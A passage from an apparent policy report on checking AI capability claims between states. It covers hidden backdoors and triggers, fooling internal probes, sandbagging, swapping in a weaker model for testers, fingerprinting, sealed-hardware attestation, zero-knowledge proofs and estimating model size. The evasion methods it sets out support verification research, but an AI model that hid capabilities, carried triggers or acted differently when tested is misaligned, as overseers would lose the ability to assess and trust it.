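A tester who has the weights might notice the backdoor's mechanism, which this construction does not try to conceal, but still could not find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, in which even a tester who reads every weight cannot tell that there is a backdoor. That theorem covers only particular simple networks with one hidden layer, not large language models, and in the main case it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

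Another of their theorems concerns retraining, the most successful method in the auditing game. It shows that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Auditors would then learn nothing from retraining the model, although its failure to respond would itself look suspicious.

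A model can sometimes conceal its capabilities without cryptography. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that a model able to draw every distinction a weaker model draws can, in principle, copy the weaker model's answers exactly. No behavioural test can then tell the two apart, however discerning the tester is. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but it does not show that any particular model could work it out. A tester can catch an imperfect copy by asking a question that the two models answer noticeably differently. Even then, the tester learns only that this is not the weaker model, and needs some idea of how honest models behave before calling the difference concealment.

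### What access to the internals changes

In Srivastava's analysis, a tester who can read the model's internals uses a probe to flag the inputs that activate the hidden behaviour. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with a risk η of failing, it is enough to have

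18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

samples from actual use and the same number from the test. The rarity of triggers in the test, ε, no longer appears. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8, and an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples of each kind. If it is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to about 250,000.

This assumes that γ is above zero and that the tester knows the probe's error rates. Suppose the 90% probe flags 26% of the inputs in use. The tester subtracts the 10% expected from false alarms, divides by 0.8, and concludes that 20% of the inputs are triggers. Now suppose the developer has trained the model so that the probe flags triggers no more often than other inputs. The probe then flags 10% of the inputs, and the same calculation gives 0%. To discover the mistake, the tester would need examples of the triggers it is trying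 to find. Something like this happened with Oak in the auditing game, where the deception probes gave no useful signal.

The theorem also assumes the tester has random samples of inputs from actual use, which may be more useful than the probe. A tester who had these samples and could judge the model's answers could run the model on them and average the losses. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 185 samples would be enough for the same accuracy. But a state hiding a hacking ability is unlikely to hand over its hackers' prompts.

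Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that testers have a better chance against backdoors taught only through the labels on training examples. The model must be able to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a tester with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 10,000 trigger examples. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93%. When the rule was hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The result does not apply to a developer who writes the rule directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. A state that trains its own models could do either.

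Practical tools for finding triggers have no such proofs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models on one task. Microsoft evaluated it on models with up to 14 billion weights, and it cannot certify a large frontier model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that trigger searches in object-detection models similarly miss a backdoor if they fail to recover the trigger's precise form.

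### How much the worst case matters

These limits all concern models that somebody could build. Srivastava says they do not imply that typical models behave this way, and ordinary models do seem to reveal more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries per request.

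Testers can even find such rare answers with few samples. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this by giving less weight to answers whose probability had risen more. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

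These methods work because a question that almost succeeds has a measurably higher chance of success than one that is far from succeeding, but a nearly correct password works no better than any other wrong one. Jones and colleagues also assume that test questions and questions in use come from the same distribution, and a deliberate trigger makes that assumption false.

Wide use makes an ability harder to hide. If a ministry's programmers ask a model for attacks in their own words, a tester's varied questions will probably bring out the ability too. If one question in 100 brings it out, about 300 are enough. The developer could recognise the tester's questions and falsify those answers, but the tester can make this risky. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for audits of fairness. In an audit of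 400 decisions, a provider that is one percentage point over the permitted gap between two groups can pass by changing two answers. If the audit includes 20 questions whose true answers the tester already knows, and the provider cannot recognise them, the chance of catching it is about 10%. The paper's protocol makes the provider answer a much larger set without knowing which answers will count, so it has to falsify many more. If it had to change 40 of the 400, the chance of catching it would be about 88%. Hacking tasks that look like everyday programming could have a similar effect, because the developer would have to spoil much of the model's everyday programming to hide the skill.

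This argument is weaker if officials use the model through a login, because the software behind it can automatically add a secret key to every prompt. Thousands of officials could then use a locked ability without knowing it was locked.

The main reason to take the worst case seriously is that the inspected party is a state. A hospital that buys a model has little reason to suspect a cryptographic lock, but an inspected state trains the model itself, can study the tester's methods, and may gain a military advantage by deceiving the tester. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Detection also depends on who chooses the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which a defender with the full model has to say whether a given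 input is a trigger. The defender can win if the trigger is chosen at random and the model belongs to a class that computers can learn efficiently. If the attacker chooses the trigger, hiding the backdoor becomes too easy, and a state would certainly choose its own.

That is a good reason not to treat any number of harmless answers as proof that an ability is absent. Asking questions is still useful, because verification needs only to raise confidence, and a state that relies on a secret key risks exposure through a single leaked prompt. That risk is smallest for a small, disciplined group such as an intelligence agency's hacking team, which is also a user that a rival would worry about. But such a team may not need a backdoor, since it could let the tester question one model and do its work with another.

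## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

An inspected party controls the server that answers the tester, so it can pass an inspection without using a backdoor by running two models and choosing which one answers the tester. Researchers call it model substitution when a service claims to run one model but answers with another.

Most research on substitution concerns fraud against customers, who pay for an expensive model and get answers from a cheap one. In an inspection, a cheating party would show the tester a weak model and keep a strong one for itself. A state with two versions of a model, such as Moonshot's two builds of Kimi K3.1 Pro, could connect the tester to the one worse at hacking and give its own hackers the other. Methods for catching customer fraud help only partly in inspections, because they usually start from a known copy of the right model.

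### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way of deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the model. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester collects several for each prompt and compares the two full sets of answers. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt from each source.

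To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the interface's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 40% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the interface. If an answer from the copy and one from the interface also match at 40% of positions on average, D is 0. If they match at only 30%, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2.

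Chance alone will make D slightly different from zero, so the tester needs to know how large D gets when the models are the same. One way to find out is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

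Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed, retrained or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). The median detection rate was 77.4% in the compression and watermarking experiments. After only 42 steps of retraining on computer code, a model's continuations of Wikipedia text had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. This is encouraging for inspections, because a copy retrained to be bad at hacking would probably also respond differently to harmless prompts.

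The test then went to commercial services. In the summer of 2024, nine companies were offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models through 31 endpoints (addresses to which a program sends its questions). Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. With a 1% false-alarm risk per endpoint, chance would explain less than one of the eleven. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

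A difference can have innocent causes, so it does not prove substitution. The provider may have compressed the right model to save money, or implemented a setting incorrectly. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists other causes, including default instructions and limits on the model's word choice, both of which providers rarely document. It argues that an audit should compare the endpoint with the whole range of legitimate ways to run the model, since comparing it with a single reference set-up would make honest providers look guilty.

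### Fingerprints

A tester can use fingerprinting to find out which model is answering. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends a service up to eight questions and passes the replies to a classifier trained on the replies of known models. The classifier picked the right one of 42 model versions more than 95% of the time, even when the service had added its own instructions.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave its origin as DeepMind, and several other models gave their name as ChatGPT. Questions such as how large the model's training set was can work better, because the answers are usually made up but differ from model to model.

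*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to check unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed the fingerprint check. At two of the resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

To test how reliable such results are, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Equality testing had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of substitutes. Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be a problem if cheating were rare. If one inspected endpoint in 100 had a substitute, about three-quarters of LLMmap's alarms would be false accusations against a government.

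A service can also pass the check and still give a misleading score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so a tester who relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a score about 47 points too low. At one reseller, the model also passed equality tests on maths and science questions but failed them on harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the lower scores.

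LLMmap is also meant to ignore small differences between versions of the same model, which is a disadvantage in an inspection. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace 22 suspect models to the models they came from, and it ranked the right parent first for only five. Even a correct answer would identify the parent without showing whether someone had removed a skill from the suspect model.

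### Compressed copies and mixed answers

Text-only tests are weakest when the substitute closely resembles the real model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared four models with copies compressed to eight bits per weight to save memory. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version, but the classifiers distinguished the originals from the copies with only about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy for unrelated models and 80% for larger and smaller models in one series.

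Equality testing also did poorly. With smaller models, it detected the compressed copy less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but when the provider mixed the answers so that only a fifth came from the compressed copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test wrongly flags honest providers.

A compressed copy of a model often matters little for an agreement about capability. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. A substitute that lowers the score a lot should usually also produce text that differs more from the original's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit based on 80 answers that flagged a different model 78% of the time and the right model with slightly altered randomness only 8% of the time. But the audit also flagged the right model 61% of the time when only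 the reasoning effort had changed. The tester would want to know about that change, because reasoning effort can greatly affect a capability score, but the change is not evidence of a second model.

The inspected party does not have to mix models at random, which gives it a more serious way to cheat. The server could send hacking questions to the weak model and everything else to the strong one. An equality test that used Wikipedia snippets would then find the strong model every time. Cai and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a provider recognises audit questions and uses the genuine model only for those. To counter selective routing, the tester can run the equality test on the answers to the hacking questions. But a tester with a reference copy could give the hacking test to that copy instead. The interface would then be useful only for checking that the party's service runs the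 same weights, which is worth knowing for an open-weight model.

### Watching an endpoint for changes

Some endpoints return each word's probability along with the word, which makes comparison far more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding and shared hardware make these values vary slightly between requests, but averaging several requests removes enough of the noise to detect changes as small as a single step of retraining. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for equality testing.

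Researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies would not share details and two others did not reply. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, returned probabilities. A provider can switch this feature off, and an inspected party with something to hide probably would.

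*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does nearly as well with text alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose the most likely next word. For some prompts, though, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then chooses the same word every time. The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies.

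In the monitoring trial, each of 53 endpoints received up to five tied prompts three times a day. If the model has not changed and each tie is even, a given prompt has a 1/4 chance of getting the same word all three times, and the chance that all five do is about 0.1%. Over 23 days, eight endpoints changed and stayed changed. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

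These methods don't need the weights, since they compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. They could show that a model has stayed the same since an inspection, but not that it was the right model on the day of the inspection or that the party's own staff were using it. The party could leave the tester's endpoint untouched for years while improving the model behind another endpoint.

### When no reference copy exists

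Equality testing needs answers from a reference model that the tester already trusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model to use as the reference, but only the inspected party has the weights of a secret model, and a reference copy it supplied could be as false as the endpoint. If a state built a weak model, described it as its best and supplied it as both the endpoint and the reference copy, the two sets of answers would match.

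A fingerprint database has the same gap, because it contains only models that someone has already queried. It could still catch a crude deception. If a state claimed to be showing its most advanced military model and the fingerprint matched a public chatbot, the tester would have good reason to doubt the claim.

Testers can also compare two endpoints with each other. A tester with official access could secretly open ordinary customer accounts and check whether both routes lead to the same model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes one way to compare closed models, by asking them about very obscure facts. Unrelated models that don't know a fact tend to guess differently, so two models that keep giving the same wrong answers probably share weights or a training history. The comparison uses only the models' answers to distinguish models that share weights from models that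 a company has retrained from scratch.

Comparing the official endpoint with what customer accounts receive makes it harder to show inspectors a special version of a product with many users. But a model used only inside a ministry has no customer accounts, so the tester has nothing to compare the official endpoint with. The tester then needs evidence from the machines that run the model, and their owner has to cooperate.

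### A test inside sealed hardware

The cooperative methods are meant to prove which model was tested without giving the tester its weights. Interest in them is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers to discuss trustworthy evidence of this kind.

The most developed method uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The method also relies on hash functions, which turn a file, in this case the model's weights, into a short string called a hash. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits itself to one exact file without revealing its contents.

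Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. Adapted to an inspection, the test would go like this:

1. The sealed area starts a program that both sides have inspected. It creates an encryption key and signs a statement containing that key and a hash of the program. The signature uses a secret key that belongs to the hardware maker.
2. The developer and the tester check the signature, and check that the hash matches the program they approved.
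3. The developer encrypts its weights, and the tester encrypts its questions and grading code, so that only the sealed area can read them.
4. The sealed area decrypts both, calculates their hashes and runs the test.
5. It releases a single overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the grading code.

The signed statement is called an attestation. The tester never sees the weights, nor the developer the questions. Releasing only one overall result also limits how much of the model a malicious grading program could leak.

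The prototype ran a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. The chosen technology could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. Memory was also so limited that the weights had to be compressed to four bits each.

| | Sealed, 4-bit model | Same number of processor cores, unsealed, 4-bit model | Unsealed GPU, 16-bit model |
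|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Sealing roughly doubled the price, but most of the extra cost came from running the model without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 50 million tokens, the budget for one of UK AISI's long hacking attempts, would take about ten months, compared with about three days on the GPU. The compressed model used in the sealed test also scored noticeably lower than the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues let the sealed hardware certify that the compressed model was made from the uncompressed one, but this does not make the two equally capable.

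Newer GPUs have sealed areas of their own, and these slow models down much less. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with the protection on and off. The protection reduced total output by 3% when the chip was handling 64 requests at once and by 15% when it was handling one.

Both experiments used models with 8 billion weights, while the largest open-weight model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion. At two bytes per weight, that model fills the memory of 40 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues reported that the technology could not yet spread a protected model over several GPUs. Later chips may well remove this limit, but measurements on one chip cannot show how much overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between dozens of chips.

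### Chips in the hands of the inspected state

An attestation is reliable only if the key that signs it stays secret. A chip's owner who extracts the key can sign a statement that any weights got any score. Cloud customers normally worry about a dishonest employee or another customer, but in an inspection the possible attacker is a state that owns the building and can spend months working on the chip in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand such an attacker. Researchers have already found several ways into sealed areas, including by measuring small physical signals that the processor gives off while it works.

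Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues relied on Amazon, and the GPU version relies on Nvidia. A Chinese government might reasonably suspect that an American company had kept secret access to its chips, and an American tester would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers and let each side choose which signature to believe. That makes a forged result less likely but increases the risk of leaking the weights and the questions, because a single compromised chip could leak them.

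In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states could eventually build chips secure enough for this purpose. They want open designs that all parties can examine, and ways to check that a manufactured chip matches its design. They think determined states could probably get around chip-based verification until these problems are solved, and that parties may have to replace insecure chips already in use.

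### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust a chip. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the model with this hash gave these answers to these questions and therefore got this score.

The developer commits to its weights before the tester sends the questions. The developer runs the model on its own machines and turns every step of the calculation into an equation, with the weights as hidden values. It then produces a short proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations. The tester can check the proof without seeing any of the weights. A state gains nothing by taking its chips apart, because a false calculation would not satisfy the equations.

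The developer sees the questions because it has to run the model on them. The tester can therefore use each question only once and needs new ones for every test, which is difficult for hacking tasks that take experts weeks to write. After the developer has committed to the weights, the tester also has to choose the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. Otherwise the developer could generate a hundred answers to every question and give a proof for only the worst one.

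The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that by 2024 a system called zkLLM needed several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion weights. If each proof takes five minutes and covers one reply, a test of 300 multiple-choice questions would take 25 hours, which is bearable. A single hacking attempt in which the model replies 1,000 times would take three and a half days, and a full test needs hundreds of attempts. The largest open-weight models are also more than 100 times the size of the one in the zkLLM example. Newer systems may be considerably faster, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster to make hacking tests practical on the largest models.

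### Re-running a sample of the work

Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs certify a test, but the tester also needs evidence about what the model does when it isn't being tested. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running part of a data centre's declared work on machines that all the parties trust, as do Baker and colleagues.

For a model that answers questions, the developer would log each prompt and answer, the random numbers used and the hash of the weights. It would regularly give the tester a hash of the log, so that the developer could not edit the entries later. The tester would choose entries at random. The developer would load the weights into the trusted machines, which would repeat the work in those entries and report only whether the results matched.

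By the same arithmetic as in the search for hidden triggers, checking 300 random entries gives a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 1% of its log. The tester has an advantage here because the sample comes from actual use and the developer has to commit to every entry before it knows which ones will be checked. Re-running 300 of three million answers would add only 0.01% to computing costs. The main expense is the trusted cluster. It has to be large enough for the biggest model and secure enough for both governments, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

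The same model can give different answers on different machines. Cai and colleagues put 100 prompts to two models through several commercial services and on their own machines, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips round numbers differently, and once one word changes, the rest of the answer may change too. The trusted machines can avoid this divergence by reading the logged answer one token at a time and checking whether the claimed model would have chosen each token. *DiFR* (2025) develops this kind of check, using the same random numbers as the original run, which gives much more information per answer than comparing two distributions. The check must still allow some tolerance for rounding, so a substitute that differs from the real model by less than that tolerance would pass.

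Baker and colleagues also list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. And the log would contain the state's prompts, which for a military hacking team may be as secret as the weights. A state might refuse to load those prompts even into a cluster it had helped secure.

### Outside the signed program

All these methods identify a file of weights, but people use weights together with instructions, tools and a token budget. A better scaffold can raise a score a lot without changing the weights or their hash, as it did for GPT-5.4-nano on software repairs. A hacking team could add its own tools to a properly certified model and do much better than the certified score. The tester can use the best tools it has, but it cannot hash tools it has never seen. Hacking tests also need target computers, and if these are outside the sealed area, the attestation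 does not cover what they do. The inspected party could then tamper with them to make the attacks fail.

Certifying that a model has the right weights also does not protect against sandbagging, because the correct model can underperform inside sealed hardware as easily as anywhere else.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues can certify both the test and everyday use. A user's prompt goes to sealed hardware, which loads a model only if its hash matches the tested model's. The hardware then signs every answer. This would suit a hospital that wants to be sure it is getting the model a regulator approved. In an inspection, though, the users are the state's own officials, who have no reason to complain if their answers come from a stronger, uncertified model.

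The tester would therefore need evidence from every machine that could run such a model, including any in undeclared systems. At known sites, it could compare the total work in the logs with the total that the chips could have done, using instruments such as power meters. Scher and Thiergart describe this accounting for limits on training, where the data centre has to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the logs account for 99% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s, the equivalent of 100 chips is still unaccounted for, and a model with 1.6 trillion weights fits on 40.

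## Estimating a model's size from its answers, price and speed

A tester without access to sealed hardware or server logs may still be able to estimate the size of the model behind an interface. A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights it contains. The leading American developers keep this number secret for their best models.

A developer can lower a model's hacking score with a little retraining, but it can't shrink the model so easily. Every weight takes up memory on the chips, and removing most of the weights would make the model worse for the developer's own users. Size also helps in estimating training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens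 therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An outside tester can't see the number of tokens and may not know how many of the weights are in use at once. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule applies to those active weights.

### Price and speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's active weights from memory, which limits how fast the model can write. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of a provider running Llama 3 70B on a machine with eight H100 chips, using two bytes per weight. The weights fill 140 gigabytes, and the eight chips together can read about 27,000 gigabytes a second. If they read the weights once per token, they could give one user at most about 190 tokens a second, but in the example the user gets 70. A tester who saw that speed and assumed the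 machine was running at its limit would conclude that the model had about 190 billion weights, nearly three times the real number. If the tester also wrongly assumed one byte per weight, the estimate would double again.

A service's price gives some further information about its model's size. Serving many users with each reading of the weights makes each token cheaper but slows the service down for everyone. The study models this trade-off, along with the limits on arithmetic and on traffic between chips, to find the fastest speed at each cost per token. A tester can work backwards from a service's price and speed to the model sizes that fit both. But the tester has to guess the hardware, the compression and the profit margin, which is why Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, considers such estimates unreliable.

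The size of a state's model would be harder to estimate than the size of a company's, because a state can set any price it likes. It can also make the model look bigger by slowing the server down. Making the model look smaller takes more effort because the server has to answer faster, but a state could do this by spreading the model over more chips for the few days of an inspection.

### What interfaces used to reveal

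In early 2024 an outsider could measure the width of some commercial models almost exactly. The width, also called the hidden dimension, is the length of the lists of numbers on which a language model does most of its computation. In its last step, the model multiplies one such list by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each prompt produces 100,000 scores that are all calculated from only 4,096 numbers. Once the tester has 4,096 independent sets of scores, every further set is a weighted sum of those. The tester can therefore find the width by sending prompts until new sets are all weighted sums of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets.

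Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and their width estimates were off by at most one for five of them. They got 757 instead of 768 for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, and found that it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They also worked out the widths of two older OpenAI models for under $20, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed a very similar method at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

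Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers could reconstruct the rest of the list by pushing different tokens to the top in turn. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model chose, and no longer let users make other tokens more or less likely.

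Ellis and colleagues estimated the width of models from their answers. They wrote prompts from unlikely mixtures of characters, such as emoji and Braille, which make the next token very unpredictable. They sent each prompt up to a million times to collect probabilities for the same tokens under many different prompts, then used those probabilities to estimate the width. They also measured how long models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths, which depends on both the width and the number of layers. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of total size were off by about 53% even when they already knew the width.

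The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. An inspected party could stop it by returning only text. Knowing a model's width alone also leaves its size uncertain. In the standard design that Ellis and colleagues assume, a model with a width of 4,096 has about 8 billion weights if it has 32 layers and about 18 billion if it has 80. A mixture of experts with the same width could be many times larger.

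### Counting obscure facts

A tester who gets only text can estimate a model's minimum size by asking it for facts it must have memorised. A model can't work out when a small museum opened the way it can work out 17 × 23, so if it knows the date, it must have stored it in its weights. Each weight can hold only a limited amount of information, so a model that knows enough such facts can't be smaller than a certain size. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* describes experiments in which the most a model could memorise rose linearly with its parameter count. Estimates of this capacity run from roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with a trillion weights could hold 2 to 4 trillion bits. Storing one year out of the last thousand takes about 10 bits, and linking it to the right museum takes more.

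Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, first published in April 2026, samples a model's knowledge with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the lowest tier, to the year Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, to the body of water into which the Bolshaya Khopa flows in the seventh. Nearly two-thirds of the questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer scientists and their publications. Li tested the questions on six models of increasing ability and assigned each one to a tier according to the weakest model that could answer it.

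The overall score A is the average of the seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. In the revised version of the paper, with N standing for billions of weights, the line is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N).

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, the tester turns the formula round:

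N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4,700 billion weights, or 4.7 trillion.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the models' scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% interval extends about 3.2 times in either direction, so for an estimate of one trillion weights it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. A few models fell far outside that range. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Only two of Li's reference models had a trillion weights or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models extend the line beyond most of the data.

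For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number of active weights. Measuring recall could therefore complement measuring speed, which depends mainly on the active weights.

### The correction

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. Sturgeon and Chan reproduced the result using Li's code and found two important faults.

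The first error was in the scoring. A model got one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. If it answered 10 of the 200 questions in a tier correctly, got 150 wrong and refused 40, its score for that tier should have been −70%. According to the paper, negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero, which in this case would add 10 points to the model's overall score. Small models gained most because they guess wrongly so often. This made the line relating score to size too flat, so a small difference in score corresponded to a large difference in size. Ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by almost five in the first version, compared with a little over two on the corrected line.

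Some of the questions were also flawed. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 gave a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each, so a model could lose a point for a true answer about a different researcher with the same name. One question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys had changed the answer.

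After correcting both faults, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. They warned against treating this as a confident estimate, since their 90% interval ran from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

Li accepted the criticism. AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li recalculated GPT-5.5's size with different scoring rules and different sets of reference models, and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and that the paper should have given a range. The revised version removes 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative.

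| Version | Wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Questions | GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Raised to zero | 1,400 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | −1 | Kept | 1,269 | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised | 0 | None possible | 1,311 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion |

Raising negative scores to zero fits the models of known size better, but that doesn't settle the sizes of the others. One reader cited the better fit in objecting to Sturgeon and Chan's correction, and also argued that the scoring rule is arbitrary. In Li's revised analysis, with negative scores raised to zero, penalties between a quarter of a point and two points all fitted the open models about equally well, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 doubled over that range, from about 760 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters. Only OpenAI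 and Anthropic could say which scoring rule gives the closest estimates for their models.

### A lower bound from famous books

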